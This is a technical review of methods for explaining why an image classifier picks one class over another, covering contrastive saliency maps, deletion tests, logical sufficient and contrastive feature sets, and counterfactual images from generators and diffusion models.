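An overview by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists several ways to measure class sensitivity. Some researchers compare the maps for the most and least probable classes, while others compare the top class with a random one. They measure similarity by the distance between the maps, rank correlation or the structural similarity index. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes the first comparison, in which a good method should give very different maps because the network should rely on different evidence for the two classes.

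The same expectation does not hold for the two most probable classes, because those classes often look alike. In the invented example, fur and muzzle raise the husky and malamute logits by the same amounts, so accurate maps of the two logits would be similar, but accurate maps of "husky rather than malamute" and "malamute rather than husky" would be exact opposites. So how similar two maps should be depends on the output they explain.

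Photographs that show two different objects give a clearer test. Gu and colleagues used VGG16 to classify photographs of zebras and elephants together, then explained its output for "zebra" and for "African elephant". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the same map for both labels and marked both animals. Their contrastive version of LRP marked only the animal that matched the label, even when the photograph showed a herd of each.

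Guided backpropagation has the same problem as LRP. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied it to photographs with several labelled objects, made one map per label and reduced each map to black and white. For every pair of labels, the two maps agreed on nearly all pixels. The maps may still have differed in strength, but the usual rescaling for display hides such differences.

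The similarity measure can also mislead. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the average distance between maps for two classes, testing deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind some LRP rules, among other methods. For some images, the two maps from deep Taylor decomposition were almost identical. For others, one class had a negative logit and its map was all zeros, which produced a large distance. The average distance therefore suggests some class sensitivity, although the method never marked different regions for different classes. Adding a large constant to every logit would make them all positive without changing any prediction.

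Gu and colleagues attribute the match between LRP maps for different classes to the forward pass. For a given image, each ReLU is either active or inactive, and each max-pooling step selects one input. Relevance can return only through the active units and selected inputs, which are the same for every class. They apply this argument to the ordinary gradient too, but that gradient uses the same paths and still depends on the class. The shared paths limit where relevance can go, but they don't determine how much reaches each pixel or with which sign. The convergence of the z⁺ rule, which keeps only positive contributions, explains the LRP result better.

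They also tested whether the maps fall on the right object. In the usual pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the box drawn around the target. Pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well on ImageNet, so they used a harder version. It keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a set share (the threshold) of the map's total, and counts a hit only if these pixels lie inside the box. Contrastive LRP was consistently more accurate than LRP on AlexNet and VGG16. But on VGG16, guided backpropagation beat both at some thresholds, even though its maps barely depend on the class. When an image shows a single object, a map can highlight it without responding to the label.

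Contrastive LRP also still gave similar maps for similar classes, and Gu and colleagues left finer distinctions to future work.

### Overlap between the top two classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested the harder pairing of the two most probable classes. Their method, also called CASE, is a variant of Grad-CAM that projects out the part of the target class's gradient shared with the gradients of the three classes most often confused with it.

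They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images for each of four convolutional networks and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image and method, they took the brightest 5% of pixels in each of the two maps and calculated the share that the maps had in common. In the table, "yes" means that a statistical test found the median overlap to be below 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
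|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by the effect of removing it, and Score-CAM by the class score when the feature map serves as a mask over the image.)

The 50% threshold is lenient, since two unrelated selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of their pixels. Score-CAM passed on ResNet even though its maps for the two labels were often identical or blank in the examples Williamson and colleagues show for that network. When they retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 five times from different random starting points, every method passed each time and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

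The DenseNet results depend heavily on the layer. The table uses the last convolutional layer, but when Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They found fewer than 20 active channels per class in the convolutional layer, compared with several hundred in the other networks, and concluded that DenseNet has a small set of highly class-specific features there.

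The low count may have a simpler explanation in DenseNet's design. In DenseNet-201, this convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, and the rest come from earlier layers. A map based on those 32 channels therefore leaves out most of the features. Such maps may differ between classes, but they explain only a small part of either class's score.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, found that features are less sensitive to class in layers closer to the input. At early layers, the gradient's remaining dependence on the class lies in how it varies across the image, and Grad-CAM removes this variation by averaging the gradient over all positions.

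CASE's success follows partly from its formula. Suppose two classes are each other's only foil, and their gradients have a cosine similarity of c. After each gradient loses its component along the other, the similarity is exactly −c. For the husky and the malamute, it changes from 0.76 to −0.76. The more similar two gradients are, the more the projection separates them, regardless of what the features mean. Averaging over three foils makes this effect less exact, but a low overlap still shows only that the maps differ, not that they mark the features that decide the class.

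### Deletion tests based on the logit

A deletion test checks a saliency map against the network's behaviour. Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the brightest point of each map with the average patch from the data set, then measured the drop in the logit of the correct class, which they call its activation.

| Method | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
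| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Contrastive LRP, all classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrastive LRP improved on LRP in both networks, but only slightly on VGG16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG16, so a method can score highest on this test while producing nearly the same map for every class.

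Srinivas and Fleuret explain what a change in the logit measures. If v is the alteration made to the image x, the density implied by the classifier's logits gives

f_c(x + v) − f_c(x) = log [p(x + v | c) / p(x | c)]

The left side is the result of the deletion test. The right side compares how probable the altered and original images are as members of class c. It involves no other class, so the test measures how much less typical of class c the image has become under the implied density. Adding the same function of the input to every logit would change the test result without changing any prediction.

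In the example, removing the fur lowers the husky logit by 2.94 but leaves the posterior at 0.95. Replacing the blue eyes with brown ones raises the logit by 0.41 but lowers the posterior to 0.37, so the classifier predicts malamute. A deletion test based on the logit would rate fur as the most important feature and blue eyes as evidence against a husky.

Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy. Both depend on all the classes, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect them. Neither is ideal for a confident prediction, because a deletion can remove much of the target's lead over the other classes without noticeably lowering its probability or changing the label. When the target is being compared with one specific class (a foil), the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

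### Deletion tests based on probability

Wang and Wang used a probability in their main test of the weighted contrast, which compares a class with its rivals in proportion to their probabilities. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on five data sets whose classes are easy to confuse, and selected images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept either the regions with positive values or those with negative values and blurred the rest. They then averaged the relative probability

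exp(f_1) / [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2)]

and its counterpart for the second class. These values depend only on the difference between the two logits. The table gives the results for the second class with Grad-CAM.

| Data set | Before blurring | Positive kept, original | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, original | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
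| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

For the birds, the original map's signs made almost no difference. Keeping the regions marked as evidence for the second species raised its relative probability to 0.406, and keeping those marked as evidence against it raised the probability to 0.418. Both changes moved the probability towards 0.5, as one would expect if blurring had merely made the image less informative. With the weighted map, keeping the positive regions made the second species more probable than the first, while keeping the negative regions made it less probable than before. Filling the removed regions with black or with the average colour gave much the same results.

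Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird test with their own code and blurred the same number of pixels for both methods. Keeping the positive regions raised the value for the second species from 0.288 to 0.461 with the original map and to 0.759 with the weighted map. These results support the published numbers, although the heat maps looked different from the published ones. They say the work was hard to reproduce because the published description lacked detail and contained a faulty equation.

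They also observe that the comparison favours the weighted contrast, because that method explains the probability and the test scores it by probability. They are therefore not surprised that it does better than a map of the logit.

A second experiment shows this clearly. Wang and Wang nudged each pixel of ImageNet images up or down according to the sign of a gradient. For a small change δ to the image, an output F changes by about

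Σ_i δ_i · ∂F/∂x_i

If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every δ_i equals ε times the sign of ∂F/∂x_i. The best guide to raising either the probability or the logit is therefore the gradient of that same quantity. In the reproduction, the weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the original gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. One could predict the results for the original and weighted gradients from the calculation alone, without running the experiment.

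The blurring test is less circular because it removes large regions instead of following a gradient for a small step. Relative probability is also the right measure for comparing two species. The test therefore gives evidence that a map of the logit is a poor guide to the choice between similar classes. But it did not include the mean or max contrast, so it does not show that the weighted contrast is the best way to compare classes.

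The advantage also depends on the top class having a close rival. When Eriksson and colleagues used only images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top class at 0.981 with the original map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 with the original map and 0.351 with the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many improbable rivals cancel each other out, so the weighted map approaches the original.

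CASE had mixed results when Williamson and colleagues deleted the brightest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On ConvNeXt, CASE beat Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM and roughly equalled the rest. On VGG, its average fall was 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. (Their text also counts Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the fall in their results table is only 0.102.)

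Williamson and colleagues suggest that regions shared by several classes can affect the probability more than regions specific to one. For example, replacing the invented husky's muzzle with a cat's face lowers the husky posterior to 0.44, almost as far as changing the eyes does. A correct map for "husky rather than malamute" must leave out the muzzle, so it would score worse on a test that counts any loss of probability.

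### Similar maps that cover only part of an object

In weakly supervised localisation, researchers train a network on class labels alone and then use its maps to find objects. They often complain that class activation maps cover only an object's most distinctive parts, such as a dog's head but not its body. This seems to conflict with the label-switching tests, because maps that show what is distinctive about a class should differ between two breeds, but in those tests they often coincide.

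The two findings are compatible if the maps show what distinguishes each class from the average class. When the logits sum to about zero, as gradient descent tends to ensure, each logit is roughly such a comparison. In the ten-class version of the example, with huskies, malamutes and eight cat breeds, the weights are:

| Feature | Husky minus average | Malamute minus average | Husky minus malamute |
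|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog muzzle | 4.87 | 4.87 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 2.38 | −1.11 | 3.49 |

The maps for the two dog breeds can be nearly identical and also incomplete. Both are brightest at the muzzle and leave out the fur that covers most of the animal. The muzzle is distinctive because most of the other classes are cats, but it does not help to tell the two breeds apart.

Several of the reported results fit this explanation. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that the mean contrast looks almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM on 200 bird species, as expected if the average logit is close to zero. Their training conditions also favoured a small average. The network needed a new last layer for the 200 species, and if its weights started as independent random numbers centred on zero, the average of the class weight vectors was initially about 7% as long as a typical one. Eriksson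 and colleagues then trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not enlarge that average.

The mean contrast and the original gradient behaved similarly on nine ImageNet networks, which supports the same conclusion. Wang and Wang also concluded that maps of the logit localise objects better, while maps of the probability focus on the contrast between classes. A comparison with the average class would often mark the object, because most other classes don't contain that object.

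The LRP maps for zebra and elephant coincided because of the backward rule, not because the classes are similar. A zebra and an elephant differ from the average class in different ways, so the two maps should mark different animals. The backward rule also explains why guided backpropagation gives near-identical maps on photographs with several objects. Near-identical maps can thus result from real similarity between classes or from a method that hardly uses the class.

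The results from *CASE* do not separate these two causes. The two most probable classes for an image are often related, which would make their Grad-CAM maps overlap for a legitimate reason, but Williamson and colleagues report one overall result per network and do not split the pairs by class similarity. Such a split would help distinguish the causes, because the average-class explanation predicts high overlap for two breeds of dog and low overlap for a dog and a cello, whereas a backward rule that converges would give high overlap for both pairs.

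The explanation also does not account for the large effect of changing the layer in DenseNet. None of these studies measured the average logit, and partial coverage could have another cause. For example, once a network reliably recognises a dog by its head, further training does little to make it use the body.

### Measures that match the question

Elisha and colleagues argue that a deletion test should depend on the question a map is meant to answer. They delete the brightest pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and average the results over the steps. Their four measures all use probabilities:

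- For one class against another, they delete the regions that favour a rival B over the predicted class A, and measure p(A) − p(B).
- For a class against its group, such as a sports car against other cars, they take half the sum of the fall in p(A) and the average rise among the group's classes.
- For a group alone, such as "car", they measure the average fall in probability over its classes.
- For one group against another, they take half the sum of the average fall in the first group and the average rise in the second.

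Elisha and colleagues built the groups from WordNet, with at least five classes in each, and tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of them had developed, extends Integrated Gradients to several layers at once. It scored highest on every measure. Integrated Gradients came last on the convolutional networks, which they attribute to its diffuse maps.

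They also conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The measures do not support this comparison because they have different ranges. The probabilities in a group of five classes sum to at most one, so their average can fall by at most 0.2, while the difference between two classes can reach 1. The published scores for single groups, around 46 for the best method on ResNet-50, cannot be percentages under the stated formula.

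The first measure also fails to subtract the gap between A and B that existed before the deletion. Since A is already the predicted class, a map that marks only irrelevant background could score well because the deletion leaves the prediction intact.

For methods with no contrastive version, Elisha and colleagues explain a target class against a group of other classes by subtracting the sum of the group's logits from the target's logit. With five classes in the group, the coefficients add up to 1 − 5 = −4, so the result is not shift-invariant, and a feature that raises all six logits equally would count strongly against the target. Subtracting the group's average logit, or the log-sum-exp of its logits, would avoid this.

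Visser and colleagues score concepts, which are recurring patterns of activation, by dividing the difference between two logits among them. They tested these scores on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from a ResNet-50's activations and measuring the change in the logit difference. The contrastive ranking produced a larger change than a random ranking did. It also outperformed a ranking by importance for the target class alone, especially for concepts that favour the foil.

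Part of this advantage is again built in, because the ranking and the test use the same logit difference. The concepts come from the penultimate layer. If only a linear layer follows it, removing one concept from the reconstructed activation changes that difference by exactly the concept's score. Visser and colleagues also removed concepts directly from the original activations, which is a more independent check. The results for the 202 pairs come from that version.

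A further test measured how specific a contrast is to the two classes. After removing the two top concepts, they calculated

specificity = Δ_pair / (Δ_pair + Δ_group)

where Δ_pair is the size of the change in the difference between the two class logits, and Δ_group is the size of the change in the contrast between a wider group, such as dogs, and all other classes. A value of 0.5 means that the two changes are equal. For beagle against English foxhound, specificity was low when the group was "dog" or "carnivore", so the concepts that mattered for this pair also carried general evidence for a dog. It tended to rise with more distant foils and with broader groups. The same pattern held across 12 target classes.

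This fits the finding that similar classes share most of their evidence. Several concepts raised both the beagle and foxhound logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with it less often.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Results from convolutional networks do not directly apply to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. A position in a late layer may therefore no longer represent the corresponding part of the image. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained on photographs of food, most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image, with or without the weighted contrast.

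Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which weights the attention matrices by the gradient of the target class, worked better. On an image of a dish for which the network's likely labels were pad thai and rice, the maps highlighted the noodles for the first label and the rice for the second, and the weighted contrast added detail. On another image, where one class was far more probable than the others, the weighted contrast made little difference. These are selected examples without a numerical test.

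Grad-CAM also scored worse on transformers in tests by Elisha and colleagues. On ImageNet, its score for one class against another was 22.6 on ResNet-50, second among the five methods, but 12.5 on the larger transformer, where it came last. On that transformer, gradient-weighted rollout scored 14.7 and Transformer Attribution, which combines attention with relevance propagation, scored 18.5. The average-class explanation is also less certain for transformers, because researchers usually train them with variants of Adam, which do not keep the sum of the class weights constant.

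Elisha and colleagues mention vision-language models only as a subject for future work. Models such as CLIP score an image against descriptions supplied by the user and can turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, so each probability depends on the other descriptions in the list. Adding "a photo of a malamute" can sharply lower the probability of "a photo of a husky", but it doesn't change the husky score or its gradient. A saliency map of that score would therefore look the same whether the alternative was a malamute or a cat.

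## Feature sets and altered images that change the decision

A saliency map gives each pixel its own score, so it can't show that two features decide a classification only in combination. Logical explanations can show this because they list sets of features that together fix the prediction or could change it. A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered so that the classifier assigns it to another class.

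### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Suppose a classifier gives an input v the label c. An abductive explanation is a set X of features that suffices for the prediction:

every input that agrees with v on all the features in X also gets the label c

A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features whose change can alter the prediction:

some input that agrees with v on all the features outside Y gets a different label

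Each set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it meets the same condition. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) describes the first set as answering why the input got class c and the second as answering why it did not get another class.

In the invented example of huskies, malamutes and tabby cats, the most probable class depends on only two of the three features:

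| Dog muzzle | Blue eyes | Label, with or without fur |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | husky |
| yes | no | malamute |
| no | yes | tabby |
| no | no | tabby |

For the animal with all three features, the only abductive explanation is {muzzle, eyes}. There are two contrastive explanations, {muzzle} and {eyes}, since changing either one changes the label. Fur appears in none of these sets, although it is the most typical husky feature.

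The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In this example, the abductive explanation {muzzle, eyes} contains one feature from each of the contrastive explanations {muzzle} and {eyes}. If the fixed features included none from some contrastive explanation, one could change the label by changing all the features in that explanation. If they include at least one from every contrastive explanation, no change to the remaining features can alter the label. Fionda and colleagues trace this duality to work by Ignatiev and others in 2020 and by Reiter in 1987.

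An input can also have several abductive explanations. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) give the example of a simple program that rejects the word "accc" but accepts "bccc" and "abcd". Changing the first letter is enough for acceptance, and so is changing the second and fourth together. The rejection therefore has two abductive explanations, one consisting of the first and second letters and the other of the first and fourth. They score each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it, so the first letter gets 1, the second and fourth get 1/2, and the third gets 0.

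Such sets also describe the AND gate with two false inputs, where changing only one leaves the output false. Each input alone is an abductive explanation, and the pair is the contrastive explanation.

Both definitions use only the predicted labels, so adding the same function of the input to every logit cannot affect them. Having eight cat breeds instead of one also would not change the husky's sets, although it changed the comparison with the average class.

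The standard contrastive explanation has no specific foil, because a change to any other label counts. But *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is easy to adapt to a specific class. The husky's contrastive explanation is then {eyes} if the foil is the malamute and {muzzle} if it is the tabby.

The feature sets do not reflect changes in the posterior that leave the label unchanged. Giving blue eyes to the animal with a cat's face and brown eyes raises its husky posterior from 0.06 to 0.44, but the label stays "tabby", so the eyes appear in no contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to some abductive explanation, so the eyes appear in no abductive explanation either.

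### From pixels to concepts

Computing these sets is hard. An input with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and an abductive explanation must hold for every possible value of the features it leaves free. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Modern solvers can often find one in practice, and collecting contrastive examples first can be quicker than searching directly for a smallest sufficient set. However, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that methods relying on such solvers struggle with current vision models, and that a set of pixels often means little to a person.

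Canizales and colleagues therefore use concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", in place of pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. Pass sentences about each concept through CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space, to get a direction for the concept.
2. Translate the classifier's internal representation of an image into CLIP's space with a linear map, and erase chosen concepts there.
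3. Translate the result back and run the classifier's last layers on it.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when all other concepts are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label.

To avoid testing every combination, they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original label, so each candidate set needs only one test. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when an image contains a concept that favours a rival class, such as the beagle concept that counted towards the foxhound in Visser and colleagues' work.

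Even with this shortcut, a vocabulary of 300 concepts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. One of their algorithms therefore considers at most two concepts at a time, and another stops after 250 rounds. A third checks whether explanations found for some images also hold for others.

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP and two convolutional networks on everyday photographs and satellite images. They grouped images by how the network behaved, so that lakes it mislabelled as pasture formed one group. In one setting, those lakes had more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. Yet in most groups, a set of ten or fewer explanations included at least one for every image. For example, "harbour" alone was a sufficient explanation for some correctly labelled images of ships.

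Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. This is partly true by definition, because an explanation covers another image only if all its concepts match, including whether each is positively or negatively present.

They also asked a language model to judge which concepts were relevant to each group. Many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts, and the common ones for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal". The irrelevant concepts may reflect unreliable reasoning in the classifier, but they could also come from errors in translating between the two spaces. Canizales and colleagues suggest that translation quality may explain why one network had less plausible explanations than the others.

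### Adding and keeping parts of an image

Other methods search for the change directly. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for a pertinent negative, which is something absent from the image whose addition would change the class. For an image x₀ of class t, they minimise

c · max(s_t(x₀ + δ) − max_{i≠t} s_i(x₀ + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

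Here s_i is the score for class i, and the change δ may only add to the image. The first term falls as a rival class's score rises past the target's, until the lead reaches κ. The next two terms keep the change small and confined to a few pixels. The last term penalises images that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images, cannot reproduce accurately.

A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the image that still gets the same class when everything else is replaced with background. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent positive still looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would have turned it into a 5.

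Both searches depend on the difference between two scores, so they are shift-invariant. The user doesn't choose the foil, because the search ends at whichever rival class is easiest to reach.

Pertinent positives are weaker than abductive explanations, since they guarantee the class only when all other features are absent. For example, the invented classifier labels the animal with fur, a muzzle and brown eyes as a malamute. Its pertinent positive is the muzzle, because an animal with only a muzzle is also a malamute. Its pertinent negative is blue eyes, which would make it a husky. The abductive explanation has to fix both the presence of the muzzle and the absence of blue eyes.

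### Swapping regions between two images

A second photograph can supply the change. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take an image I that the network assigns to the target class and an image I′ that it assigns to the foil. They divide each image's late-layer features f into a grid of cells and replace some cells of the first with cells of the second:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

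The vector a marks the cells to replace, P determines which cell of I′ goes where, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. Finding the fewest swaps that change the label would take too long, so the method repeatedly makes the single swap that most increases the foil's log probability. With a 7-by-7 grid, the first step compares 2,401 swaps.

Across 200 bird species, changing the label took an average of 7.4 swaps with a random foil and 5.3 with a similar species. The choice of foil also affected where the swaps occurred. The most important cell in the original image was the same 78% of the time across different photographs of the same foil species, but only 42% of the time across different foil species. Reporting a single "important region" for the target would therefore hide much of the variation.

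The swapped regions lay on the birds 97% of the time, but showed the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The network receives a mixture of features rather than a real picture, so such a swap can change its output without corresponding to any possible bird.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (*Making Heads or Tails*, 2022) therefore allow swaps only between matching parts, and report 27% greater semantic consistency than a competing method. This restriction makes the result easier to read, but the classifier may not divide birds into the same parts.

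### SCOUT's three maps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, replace the search with a product of three heat maps:

d = a_target · (max a_foil − a_foil) · a_confidence

The product is large in regions that support the target, don't support the foil, and contribute to the classifier's confidence. It includes the confidence map because the target and foil maps overlap heavily for similar classes. Computing the product for one image, and then for an image of the foil with the two classes reversed, gives a matched pair of highlighted regions.

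The test of SCOUT used bird parts that differ between species according to human annotations. On VGG16, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 for random foils and 0.64 for similar foils, compared with 0.76 and 0.56 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. SCOUT was also more than 1,000 times faster. However, the annotations describe differences between real birds, so the test doesn't establish that the classifier used those differences.

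Only one of the three maps depends on the foil, and this can distort the result. Suppose we apply the published formulas to the invented husky, using the posteriors and taking the largest one as the confidence. All the weight falls on the eyes when the foil is the malamute, and 98% still does when the foil is the tabby, although the muzzle distinguishes a husky from a tabby much better than the eyes do. The target and confidence maps both follow the husky posterior, whose gradient mostly reflects the closest rival, the malamute.

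### Searching a generator's images

Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, search among images that a generator can produce. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, its latent code, into an image. They first find the code z₀ that best reproduces the input, and then solve

minimise ‖z − z₀‖²

subject to log p(target) = log p(foil), with both higher than the log probability of every other class

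The altered image lies on the boundary between the target and the foil, and the explanation is its difference from the original image. The generator does not reproduce the input exactly, so Feghahati and colleagues add the difference between the input and its reproduction to every image it generates.

The second condition matters because a method without it often found images where the target and the foil tied but a third class was more probable. The resulting explanations included features of that third class.

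In the best-known test, researchers trained a network on photographs of faces with three labels: blonde female, dark-haired female and dark-haired male. It reached 95% accuracy. The explanation for why it classified a woman as having one hair colour rather than the other marked her eyes. When the researchers manually lightened the eyes in a photograph of a dark-haired woman, the network's probability for "blonde female" rose.

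In Feghahati and colleagues' test, eye colour influenced the classifier, but changing it did not come close to reversing the decision. Even with the eyes at their lightest, the probability of "dark-haired female" stayed above 0.9 and that of "blonde female" below 0.1. This does not support their conclusion that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour, because the hair may have had a much larger effect.

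A second test, in which the researchers added a grey square to every training image of an 8, had a clearer result. The trained network recognised only 5% of 8s without the square, and labelled 77% of other digits as 8 when they contained it. To explain why the network had not classified a digit as an 8, the method drew the missing square.

Feghahati and colleagues also point out that an explanation conflicting with human understanding of the task reveals a problem, but a sensible explanation does not rule out other problems with the classifier.

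### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Most recent work replaces these generators with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes how the main methods developed. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal towards the foil. ACE starts from a change that misleads the classifier and uses a diffusion model to make that change more meaningful. FastDiME saves time by estimating the final image in a single step, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable.

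Steering also requires a classifier that works on noisy images. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that existing methods produce fragile explanations because they rely on external classifiers for this. If a second classifier steers the edit, the result may also reflect the features that classifier uses rather than those the original uses.

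Much current work tries to confine the changes. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that earlier methods altered many parts of an image at once, which makes it hard to tell which part mattered. Their method changes only a region chosen in advance. If the edit changes the decision, the region must contain a contrastive explanation in the logical sense, because every pixel outside it stays the same. A failed edit doesn't rule one out, since the method may have missed a change that works.

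*MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to select the regions, and needs no additional training. Oueslati and colleagues combine a gradient-based mask with concepts that users can switch on and off. On benchmarks including photographs of faces, their method changed the label at least as often as earlier methods, and its altered images looked closer to the originals. A gradient-based mask can still leave out a deciding feature if the gradient at the original image misses it.

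### When the smallest change is invisible

The smallest change that reverses a classifier's decision is often an adversarial one that people cannot see. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose these range from 0 to 1, and the derivatives of the difference between two logits have an average size of 0.01. As long as the derivatives stay roughly constant, shifting each value by 0.01 in the right direction changes the difference by about 15, which is enough to overturn odds of three million to one.

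Counterfactual images and adversarial examples solve much the same problem under different constraints. Dhurandhar and colleagues present their method as an adaptation of adversarial attacks that searches separately for additions and deletions. Goyal and colleagues take their changes from a second photograph because they expected direct pixel changes to be hard to interpret. Feghahati and colleagues use a generator because speckled noise would not help a person understand what the classifier had learned.

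Adversarial changes also affect abductive explanations. If changing any 100 pixels of a photograph could reverse the decision, then by the hitting-set duality, a sufficient set would have to leave fewer than 100 pixels free. It would contain almost the whole image, so it would explain very little.

### What realism adds

Requiring a realistic result makes the change visible in most cases, but it also adds a model of typical images to the explanation. Suppose a method looks for an image x′ that maximises the sum of log p(foil | x′), from the classifier, and log p(x′), from the generator. This amounts to maximising log p(x′ | foil), as with the class images of Montavon and colleagues. The method therefore looks for a typical member of the foil class, and only a penalty on distance from the original image keeps x′ similar to it.

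Suppose a husky in the invented example has a muzzle and blue eyes but no fur. Changing its eyes to brown is enough to make the classifier label it a malamute. That change raises log p(x′ | malamute) by 3.89, and restoring the fur raises it by 2.94. If the penalty for each changed feature is below 2.94, the realistic counterfactual has both brown eyes and fur. A user could conclude that the missing fur had counted against "malamute", although fur has no effect on the classifier.

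The digits in Dhurandhar and colleagues' work show a similar effect. With the autoencoder, the pertinent positives contained all the pixels selected without it, plus others that the classifier did not need, since its confidence was the same without them. For a handwritten 2, a small part of the tail became a much thicker tail and a longer curve, which were easier to recognise.

A realistic counterfactual can still reflect the classifier as well as the generator. Feghahati and colleagues used the same generator to explain four versions of a digit classifier, whose accuracy on the digit 8 ranged from 0 to 99%. As the accuracy rose, the answers to "why not 8?" looked more like genuine differences from an 8. In another test, explanations made with a generator trained on a different collection of faces still marked the eyes. However, neither test separates the classifier's influence from the generator's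 for a particular pixel.

A method can also produce a realistic edit in which the visible change does not affect the decision and faint leftover changes reverse it. A useful check is to apply only the visible change, as Feghahati and colleagues did with the eyes. The size of the effect should be reported alongside the edited image.

### Robust classifiers and faint features

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* gets visible changes another way, by using an adversarially trained network, whose decisions take a larger change to reverse. This works well when the robust network is the one in use. If a company uses an ordinary network, though, the counterfactual explains the robust substitute's decision, and the ordinary network may decide differently.

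Another possible view is that imperceptible features really do determine the class. Suppose each pixel has an average brightness of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in another, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single pixel identifies the class only 51% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 pixels in an image identifies it 99.9% of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.06 turns a typical member of the first class into an equally typical member of the second, although the change is tiny compared with the noise.

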